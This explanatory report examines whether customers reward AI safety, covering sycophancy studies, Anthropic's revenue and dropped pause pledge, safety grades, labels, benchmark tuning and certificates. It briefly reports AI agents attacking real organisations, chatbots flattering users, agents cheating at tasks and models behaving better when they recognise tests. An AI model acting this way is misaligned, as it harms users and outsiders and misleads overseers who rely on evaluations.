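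Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that users also fail to notice when sycophancy makes advice less useful. The ordinary chatbot moderated people's choices by 0.22 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic one by a statistically insignificant 0.03. The sycophantic chatbot also seemed to reduce errors less on tasks with a correct answer. Yet it left participants more certain of their decisions, and they rated it only 0.07 points less useful. A company that relied on those ratings would hardly notice that its advice had lost most of its moderating effect.

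Some users do learn to detect sycophancy. One person in Noshin and colleagues' study gave ChatGPT deliberately bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots, or asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed. These checks take effort and often require the user to know the right answer already, so they are least practical for people who seek advice because they don't know what to do.

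Hidden harm can't explain every choice, however. The people who chose the sycophantic assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' study mostly valued how it made them feel, and some of the Reddit users recognised the affirmation and still wanted it. They may have been willing to accept worse advice in return for comfort. But a person can recognise that a chatbot is flattering him without realising that the flattery may make him less willing to apologise.

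Cheng and colleagues suggested in 2025 that people's preferences may shift once they notice sycophancy. None of these studies tested this directly. A simple test would repeat the choice between three assistants after telling a random half of the participants how each one tends to affect people's decisions and relationships. If far fewer than 55% of the informed group chose the sycophantic assistant, ignorance of these effects would explain much of the preference. If the share barely changed, information alone would do little to reduce demand for sycophancy. A company that made its assistant more candid would then have to accept lower ratings or find a way to disagree that users don't mind.

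## Has safety won customers for AI companies?

If buyers can't see most of the danger in an AI system, and sometimes prefer the version that is worse for them, a company is likely to gain few customers by being careful. Anthropic has argued that a company can be both safe and commercially successful. Its sales have grown very quickly, but customers may have chosen Claude for reasons unrelated to safety.

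### The race to the top

Anthropic (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards rather than cut back on safety to keep up with less careful rivals. Applied to sales, the idea is that a visibly safer company attracts customers, so its rivals have to become safer to compete. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that safety attracts customers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told *Fortune* that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI.

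Some evidence suggests that rivals copy safety measures. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the frontier safety frameworks that leading developers now have. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed. But all of this could have happened without any customer changing supplier. The companies may have wanted to reassure regulators, staff or the public.

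In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argued that competition improves the models themselves, because the pressure to release new ones has led companies to build better tools for finding misbehaviour. His main example is Petri, an AI system that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or sycophancy. A separate model scores the results. Misbehaviour scores fell sharply during 2025, and Rinehart credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with significant progress. His argument is plausible, but he offers no sales figures, and the scores might have fallen because models became better at recognising tests.

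Rinehart calls xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "a different story altogether". This exception illustrates the main objection to relying on a race to the top. Competition can make some developers safer without making all of them safe enough. Meta published a safety framework about 17 months after Anthropic did. A careless company can also keep selling to customers who don't mind, and one such company may be enough to cause a disaster.

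Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei has called for a national standard and supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the wider industry may not adopt similar safety measures.

### Why businesses buy Claude

Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October 2026, ahead of a planned stock-market listing. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It had also overtaken OpenAI among the mostly American business clients of Ramp, a company that handles card and invoice payments. In April 2026, 34.4% of them paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic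 overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had barely changed.

Claude's ability to write code probably explains much of this growth. Buyers can judge that ability for themselves, unlike most kinds of safety. Two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for roughly $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualised revenue at one point in 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), a sceptical article about AI finances. Inter Capital, an investment firm, puts Claude's share of business coding at 42% to 54%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. It also credits Anthropic's safety research and unusual ownership structure with making Claude the default choice in finance, law and healthcare. Its account is promotional, so it is weak evidence for either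 claim.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) offers another explanation, that Anthropic focused on business customers early. In the spring, Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, listed costs, outages and declining quality as the main threats to Anthropic's lead. If customers were staying because of safety, one might expect the list to include a loss of trust in Anthropic's safety.

Total revenue is also a poor guide to what most businesses want, because a few customers spend so much. Ramp found that 1% of companies account for 80% of its clients' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The number of companies that pay for Claude is more informative, since a small law firm counts as much as a large software company, but it doesn't show why they chose it either.

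No independent survey about the leading AI companies appears to have asked buyers to rank safety against price and capability. Menlo Ventures, the venture capital firm that published *2026* (2026), a report on business spending on AI, has invested in Anthropic and would profit if buyers believed that Anthropic's products were safer. Several of Ramp's investors have also backed Anthropic, although Ramp's payment records are harder to slant than opinions.

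The wording of such a survey would also matter, because a purchasing manager who ranks "safety" first may be thinking of confidential files rather than biological weapons. A choice experiment with business buyers, like those on consumer privacy, would avoid this confusion.

### Safety that the customer feels

Amodei could be right that businesses want controllable models, but the market could still fail to protect people other than those customers. Whether it does depends on who benefits from a safety measure.

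| Safety measure | Who mainly benefits | What the customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| An agent asks before it deletes files | The customer | Fewer expensive mistakes |
| An agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page | The customer and its clients | Usually nothing, unless the protection fails |
| A filter blocks help with biological weapons | Everyone else | Harmless requests that it blocks by mistake |
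| Strong security stops thieves from copying the model | Everyone else, and the developer | Almost nothing |

Competition should give companies a fairly strong reason to pay for the first measure, because a customer who loses files will complain or leave. It gives companies much less reason to pay for the last two. A filter that often blocks biologists' legitimate work may even drive customers away.

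Safety for customers and safety for outsiders partly overlap. A model that stays within the limits of its task is less likely to delete its user's files and also less likely to break into a stranger's server. Business customers may therefore fund some research that protects outsiders. But a company can reduce accidents for its customers without doing anything about people who deliberately misuse its model, so a rise in sales of "reliable" AI isn't evidence that the public is safer.

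### Did consumers switch after the Pentagon dispute?

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude. OpenAI announced a deal with the department the same day. Neither company's chatbot had become safer or more dangerous for ordinary users, so users' reaction offers rare evidence of whether people will switch chatbots because of how a company's AI might affect others.

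Sensor Tower, which measures app use, found that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on the Saturday as on the day before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing the same firm, reported that Claude became the most popular iPhone app that day and the most popular app across all phones in the United States by Monday. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described a boycott of ChatGPT over the contract.

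The scale of the switch is harder to judge because Sensor Tower didn't say what share of ChatGPT's users left. It did report that daily uninstalls over the first four days averaged three times the previous month's rate. The extra uninstalls therefore equaled about eight ordinary days' worth, which is a noticeable loss but not a mass departure.

ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* gives Sensor Tower's figures for new downloads. Claude's rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, so they roughly doubled in two days. ChatGPT's rose by 14% just before news of the partnership, then fell by 13% and 5% over the weekend. If those changes came on consecutive days, ChatGPT's downloads ended up only about 6% below their level before the rise.

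Some of the new users may have tried Claude only because they had just heard of it. Others may have been protesting against President Trump, who had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". The app is also free, and people can use it without giving up ChatGPT. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) said that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

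Consumers can bring in business sales later. In its prospectus, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they recommend Claude at work. Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's figures less than two months after the dispute. But its share had been rising quickly for a year, so it might have taken the lead that spring anyway.

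The refusal also cost money. Quiroz-Gutierrez valued OpenAI's defence contract at $200 million. Replacing a contract of that size would take about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. Most people who download a free app never pay for it, so the surge in downloads may not have covered the loss.

Even so, this is the best evidence that a company can attract users by protecting people other than its customers. The circumstances were unusually favourable: the dispute was in the news, the two companies had made opposite choices, and the alternative was free. Most safety decisions get far less attention. Three days before it lost the contract, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough, and users still came to Claude in large numbers.

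### Did the incidents of summer 2026 drive customers away?

From July to September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had attacked real organisations. If customers punish unsafe companies, business spending on their products should have fallen.

Kharazian reported that spending by Ramp's clients on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, showed "virtually no growth" in August and September. Among the 1% of firms that spend the most on AI, spending fell from $9,873 per employee in July to about $8,570 in August, then recovered to $9,568 in September.

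But businesses kept using more tokens. Kharazian attributed the flat spending mainly to lower prices. If the price of a token falls by 20% and a firm uses 25% more tokens, its bill stays the same. Firms that were frightened of AI would presumably have used less of it. The share of Ramp's clients paying for AI also rose slightly in September, to 55.9%. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that spending reached a new peak in October.

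Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion, according to Bloomberg, as cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The prospectus didn't include full results for the quarter, but it did include revenue per employee, which implies sales of about $35 billion in the year to September, consistent with Bloomberg's figure.

Growth of 45% in three months was a sharp slowdown. The half-year total implies that revenue grew by nearly 150% between the first and second quarters, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. thezvi blames the slowdown on complaints about the quality of several Claude models, problems over the retention of customers' data, and a strong new model from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. He thinks Anthropic struggled in that quarter relative to OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the most notorious attack of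 the summer. That would be hard to explain if customers were mainly choosing the company with the fewest incidents.

The incidents may still have had an effect that these figures can't show. Sales might have grown faster without them, and a large firm may take months to replace a supplier. Ramp's data also leave out consumers. Any loss of confidence might have spread across the industry, because both leading companies were involved. In its prospectus, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the industry's reputation and hurt Anthropic's own business.

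The victims were also outsiders, so a bank whose coding assistant had worked perfectly all summer had no selfish reason to change it after another company's agents broke into Hugging Face. An agent wiping the bank's own records would have been a better test of whether businesses pay for safety when it affects them directly.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The company removed this pledge in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it explained that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

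Suppose two companies are deciding whether to pause for safety work, and each cares only about its own annual profit.

| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company continues | $10 billion | $14 billion |
| Company pauses | $4 billion | $9 billion |

The company earns more by continuing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and earn $10 billion each. A joint pause would have cost each company only $1 billion, while pausing alone would cost the company that paused $6 billion.

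Customers could change this by shifting profit to whichever company paused alone. If they shifted $7 billion, that company would earn $11 billion instead of $4 billion, and the company that continued would earn $7 billion instead of $14 billion. Both companies would then do better by pausing. A race to the top would require this incentive, and shifting less than $5 billion would change neither company's decision.

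Anthropic evidently doesn't expect a reward large enough to let it pause alone. It now promises to delay a highly capable model while it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match. In the first case a delay does it relatively little harm, and in the second its competitors have accepted similar burdens. It also promises a serious effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could introduce at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

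Competition was only one reason for the change. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Poor measurement weakened the case for a collective response, which might have made a pause practical. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company probably couldn't achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

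The change may have made less practical difference than it seems. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had an escape clause that applied if rivals lacked equivalent safeguards, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and promised regular reports on its models' risks. Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favourably than they had at first, partly because they preferred an honest account of the constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

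Companies do sometimes hold back on their own. OpenAI paused some training and shelved a model in 2026, but only after its agents had attacked real organisations. According to thezvi, Anthropic said in the October prospectus that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

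## What can disclosures, grades and labels tell a buyer?

Buyers can't reward a careful company unless they can see that it is careful. Disclosures, grades and labels could help them see this. A disclosure is what a developer publishes about its own product or conduct. A grade is an outsider's rating on a fixed scale, and a label is a short mark that the buyer sees while choosing. A label takes seconds to read and a disclosure may take days, but a buyer who relies on a label has to trust whoever did the measuring.

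### What a business can learn from a system card

Suppose an accounting firm wants an AI agent to process invoices and expects to give it 5,000 tasks a month. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives two relevant failure rates: 0.063% in the replayed coding tasks and 3.0% in the simulated office work with the default instructions. At the first rate the firm would have about 3 incidents a month, and at the second about 150. Processing invoices differs from both software development and the deliberately difficult office tests, so the firm can't tell from the card which rate is closer to what it should expect.

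The firm can still use the card to choose between OpenAI's models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on both measures, and its rates would mean about 7 and 400 incidents a month. The card is less useful for choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic, because each company designs many of its own tests. The contract is the only place the firm might find some of what it needs to know, such as who bears the loss from a misdirected payment.

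### What SB 53 adds

Developers write their own system cards, and until recently no American law specified what the cards had to include. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a minimum. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use, how they protect their models from theft and when they bring in outside assessors. If they change the framework significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

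When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role outside evaluators played. The company may redact trade secrets and details whose release would weaken security. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The accounting firm's misdirected payments fall far below that threshold. The law also sets no minimum level of safety and no common test, so two companies can comply with documents that nobody can compare. It does give a buyer some reason to believe the companies' promises, because breaking them is now illegal.

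A framework is probably most useful for excluding vendors. A bank or a government department could refuse to buy from any developer that hasn't published one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no framework, and the French company Mistral has yet to publish a full one. This test would not help a household choose between ChatGPT and Claude, because the developers of both have published frameworks.

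### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers reveal about their main models and how they build, sell and monitor them. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

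Part of the fall occurred because the researchers changed the index's indicators and made several stricter. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74% the year before.

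The three highest scores went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may be getting answers that consumers don't. But Anthropic also depends heavily on business customers, and it scored in the middle with OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. We would expect a stronger incentive if large customers were choosing vendors for their openness.

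A total score can also hide the item that matters most to a particular buyer. Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned, as well as others that OpenAI did not. One of the two it missed was for disclosing its policy on keeping and deleting data. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives the example of a law firm that uses AI to summarise contracts and needs to know how the vendor stores them. Such a firm should check that indicator before the total. Exame also points out that the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is, so a company could earn a point by clearly describing a dangerous practice.

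### Three grades for three different things

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, produces AILuminate, which grades a model's answers. Its official test contains 12,000 hidden prompts per language across 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. A group of AI models judges which answers break the rules. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that most of the grades compare the model with a reference, which combines the results of the two safest small models that anyone can download.

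The table shows what this means if the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its answers, and if it later improves to 1%.

| Grade | Rule | Reference at 2% | Reference at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of answers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Under half the reference rate | Under 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | Over 1.5 times the reference rate | Over 3% | Over 1.5% |
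| Poor | Over 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% | Over 3% |

A chatbot that breaks the rules in 2% of its answers would fall from Good to Fair without changing. This is reasonable for a buyer who wants to compare a product with what is available now, but "Good" does not mean the risk is low. To earn Excellent, a system could break the rules on at most 11 of the 12,000 prompts, and none of the first 15 systems earned that grade.

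AILuminate could help a firm choose a model for a public chatbot, especially if the firm looks at the grades for each hazard. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) encourages organisations to use the benchmark when they assess vendors. But the benchmark covers only single questions and answers, and the published grades from its first version are for models from 2024.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies. For its July 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, including safety benchmarks, protection for whistleblowers and military work. Seven experts read the evidence and graded nine companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averaged those six results for each company's overall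 grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index covers things that no test of a model's answers can detect, such as a company breaking a promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers criticised four leading companies for weakening or dropping commitments to pause development. But the institute relies mostly on what companies publish and can't verify it. The institute's own views also affect the grades a little. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe.

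Only one of the six areas, "current harms", is mainly about how the products behave. Meta came fourth overall but got a D- in that area, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both well behind Meta overall, each got a C-. An investor or a pension fund might care more about the overall grade because it has a stake in the whole company. The grade for current harms is probably a better starting point for someone buying a chatbot, though even that grade covers military use and watermarks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

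Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for families, assesses whether AI products are suitable for children. Its reviewers use each product much as a child or teenager would and put it in a risk category. In September 2025 it rated both the under-13 and teen versions of Google's Gemini high risk. It said both were essentially the adult product with extra protections, and could still give children unsafe advice about drugs and mental health. Google replied that it had safeguards for under-18s but accepted that some answers were not what it had intended.

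These ratings are the easiest of the three for a parent to act on. But they rest on expert judgement and a limited number of conversations, so they are more likely to reveal common problems than rare ones. A parent comparing ChatGPT with Gemini might also want to know that Common Sense Media has worked with OpenAI on guidance for families since 2024.

| Company | AILuminate, late 2024 (model answers) | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (company conduct) | Common Sense Media, September 2025 (risk to children) |
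|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: Very Good | C+, first of nine | Claude: minimal |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: Good | C, second | ChatGPT: moderate |
| Google | Gemma 2 9b: Very Good; Gemini 1.5 Pro: Good | C, third | Gemini for teenagers: high |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: Good | D+, fourth | Meta AI: unacceptable |
| Mistral | Mistral Large: Fair; with a filter: Good | F, ninth | – |

Meta's largest model got the same AILuminate grade as GPT-4o, but reviewers of children's products rated Meta much lower than OpenAI. Mistral's model, with a filter added, also matched GPT-4o's grade, but the company ranked last for its conduct. Some of these differences may reflect real changes, because the assessments were made up to 19 months apart and cover different products. But even if all three were made on the same day, they could disagree without any being wrong, because a company with no whistleblowing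 policy can still have a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb.

Even a grade for one kind of behaviour may not apply to all of a company's models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes test results for 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including some released in November 2026. In its test of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that models with openly available files did worst. With gaps this wide, a firm about to give an agent access to its accounts has good reason to check the results for the exact model it is buying.

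### Do people pay attention to labels?

No safety label for AI chatbots appears to be in general use, but some countries label the security of connected devices such as cameras and routers. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency runs a scheme with four levels, shown as stars. The first two levels rest largely on the manufacturer's own declaration, and the upper two require laboratory tests. A four-star label therefore differs from a one-star label in the kind of evidence behind it as well as the level of protection.

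Experiments suggest that shoppers would use security labels. In *Security Update Labels* (2020), Morgner and colleagues asked more than 1,400 people to choose between devices that differed in several features, including how long the maker guaranteed security updates. The guarantee accounted for between 8% and 35% of the influence on people's choices, and it mattered most for products that people thought risky. Johnson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with several label designs in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (2020). People would pay as much for two of the labels as for premium features. A label that implied weak security didn't attract buyers, so a manufacturer with a poorly secured product probably wouldn't display one voluntarily.

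Neither experiment required anyone to buy a device. *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a real purchase by giving 180 people a financial reason to answer honestly. The participants were also willing to pay a significant premium for better security and privacy practices. They most valued storage that removed their identity from the data. They least valued a second login step, mainly because they found it a nuisance, although it is a standard defence against stolen passwords. So a label can tell buyers that a protection exists without persuading them that it is worth the trouble.

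There is less evidence on AI labels. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased people's trust in it and willingness to use it, especially for high-stakes decisions. The study didn't measure what they would pay. In the shopping experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people who had used the AI bid an average of about 35 cents for a guarantee against data leaks.

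In all these experiments, people responded to labels whose accuracy they could not check. That is encouraging if the labels are accurate, but misleading labels might attract customers just as well.

### What hygiene grades and crash ratings did

Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades in 1998. An A required at least 90 out of 100 points in a health inspection, and restaurants displayed their grade cards near the entrance. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began responding to differences in hygiene. They also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California and concluded that the cards had reduced admissions for food poisoning by 20%. For years the cards were the standard example of a grade that made people safer.

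A later reanalysis overturned the last finding. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more hospital data and added cases of illness that doctors had to report. It showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before grading began. Illness would therefore have fallen afterwards even without the cards, and it fell similarly in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The 20% figure can't be used as evidence that the cards affected health, though the reanalysis doesn't prove that they had no effect.

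Restaurant inspections in other cities show that grades can become uninformative. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so diners could rarely use grades to choose between restaurants. In New York, a good score was a poor predictor of how clean the restaurant would be at its next inspection. Disputes over grades also took up time that inspectors could have spent on more dangerous kitchens.

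Crash ratings have a better record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, crash-tests new cars and rates them from good to poor. Teoh and Lund (2011) compared its side-impact ratings with a decade of real accidents. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjusting for differences such as the driver's age and the car's weight. This shows that the rating measured something that mattered, though not how many buyers chose a car because of it. Manufacturers had a reason to improve their cars even if only some buyers paid attention to the ratings.

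### How AI compares

Crash ratings work partly because the hazard is easy to define and measure. A dummy records the force on its chest, and years later researchers can use death records to check whether that measurement was useful. Hygiene inspectors can at least measure the temperature of a fridge. AI testers can count harmful answers, but there are doubts about what those counts represent. No published study appears to have shown that people who use higher-graded chatbots come to less harm, and until one does, an AI grade is more like a hygiene score than a crash rating.

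Ratings also need to reach people while they are choosing. American dealers must show the government's crash ratings on the window sticker of a new car, or state that it has none. App stores show an age rating and a privacy summary for a chatbot, based largely on the developer's own answers, but no independent safety grade. They could display one, and so could the online catalogues that businesses use to buy models. But employees often use whatever their employer has chosen, and many people use AI built into another product without choosing it. A single letter grade would also be harder to justify for AI than for a car, because the risk depends so much on the user.

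Finally, sellers mustn't be able to game the inspection. A hygiene inspector can arrive unannounced, and the insurers' institute usually buys its cars from ordinary dealers. An AI tester can open an ordinary account too, but the seller can easily notice thousands of harmful prompts from one customer. Some models also recognise tests without the seller's help. Volkswagen deliberately installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An AI model may similarly behave better during tests without anyone having intended it, and a tester would find that even harder to rule out.

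### Selective reporting and tuning to the test

A developer can make its product look safer without making it safer by choosing what to publish. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all leading developers report results on the same well-known capability benchmarks, but few report results on benchmarks of responsible AI. Independent testers sometimes withhold information too. MLCommons has published draft results of a test of how well models resist jailbreaks without naming the models. That may be fair while the test is unfinished, but a buyer can't use the results.

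Compulsory publication works only if the law specifies the test. SB 53 requires a summary of each company's own assessment, so the company can choose the methods. If every developer had to take the same test and publish the result, a missing score would be a violation rather than a gap that buyers might overlook. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing, and recommended compulsory transparency. It also argued that voluntary commitments had largely failed to prevent harm from social media. The drawback of a compulsory test is that developers would have even more reason to concentrate on whatever it measures.

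Tuning to the test means improving the score without improving the attribute it is meant to measure. In crash testing, for example, the insurers' institute introduced a test in 2012 in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and many of the cars earned good ratings. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one would have earned a good rating. The institute then began to rate the passenger's side as well. The original test was worth having because drivers had become safer, but the rating had overstated how well the cars protected their occupants as a whole.

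AI developers can tune more easily, since they can train a model on the questions themselves. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with a US government centre, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn those questions without getting better at similar ones. Scale therefore kept the data for its new chemistry benchmark private. Half of AILuminate's prompts are public and half are hidden, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that no tested model had advance knowledge of the evaluation prompts or access to the judge. Comparing results on the two halves can also reveal tuning. If a model broke the rules on 0.5% of the public prompts and 2% of equally difficult hidden ones, its developer had probably trained it on the public set.

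When a tester sends hidden questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may have a record of every one, so the questions may not stay hidden. A programme that the US standards agency NIST launched in July 2026 may offer a solution. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, developers submit their models for testing in a closed environment, so that the questions can't end up in training data. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety rather than the safety of the models, and participation is voluntary.

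Testers can also change the questions regularly, since a developer can't train on attacks that nobody has invented yet. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models, and uses their attacks in its tests. Its November 2026 round drew about 4,500 participants, who succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. But new questions make results harder to compare over time. Suppose model A fails 3% of the questions in one round and model B fails 5% in the next. If an older, unchanged model failed 4% in the first round and 8% in the second, the second round was roughly twice as hard, and B is probably the safer of the two. Without the older model's results, a buyer would have chosen A.

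Outsiders can't inspect hidden questions, so they have to trust whoever keeps them. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, is also on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's models do well on Gray Swan's tracker. That doesn't make the results wrong, and Gray Swan publishes a policy on its independence. A second group could check the ranking with its own hidden questions.

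## When can a certificate or an outside audit be believed?

Buyers who can't test an AI system themselves may be able to rely on someone else who has examined it. A certificate is a statement by a body other than the seller that a product or company meets a published standard. An audit is an examination by an outsider who sees evidence that the public doesn't, such as internal records. That access can reveal things no customer would notice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an audit of American Airlines' booking program, which the company extended to other airlines in the 1980s. The audit found that the program always listed American's flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive.

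Before relying on a certificate or an audit, a buyer needs to know what the examiner looked at and how often a bad product would have passed.

### What the examiner looked at

Some certificates cover only how a company manages its work. The main one for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023. A company that follows it must assess the risks of its AI, decide who is responsible for them, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. Separate certification bodies check this and issue the certificates, usually for three years with a shorter check each year. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had one.

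The standard sets no maximum failure rate. Two companies could both hold the certificate even if one's chatbot gave dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 100 and the other's in 1 in 10,000. A company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer should check that it includes the product.

A company can have its process certified and still make its product differently. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. The company secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone, and French inspectors discovered this in 2010. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a body like TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, although it had to act on any evidence that something was wrong.

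Other certificates cover a product. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must first carry out a conformity assessment to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cyber-security. The company then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the same mark used on products such as toys and kettles.

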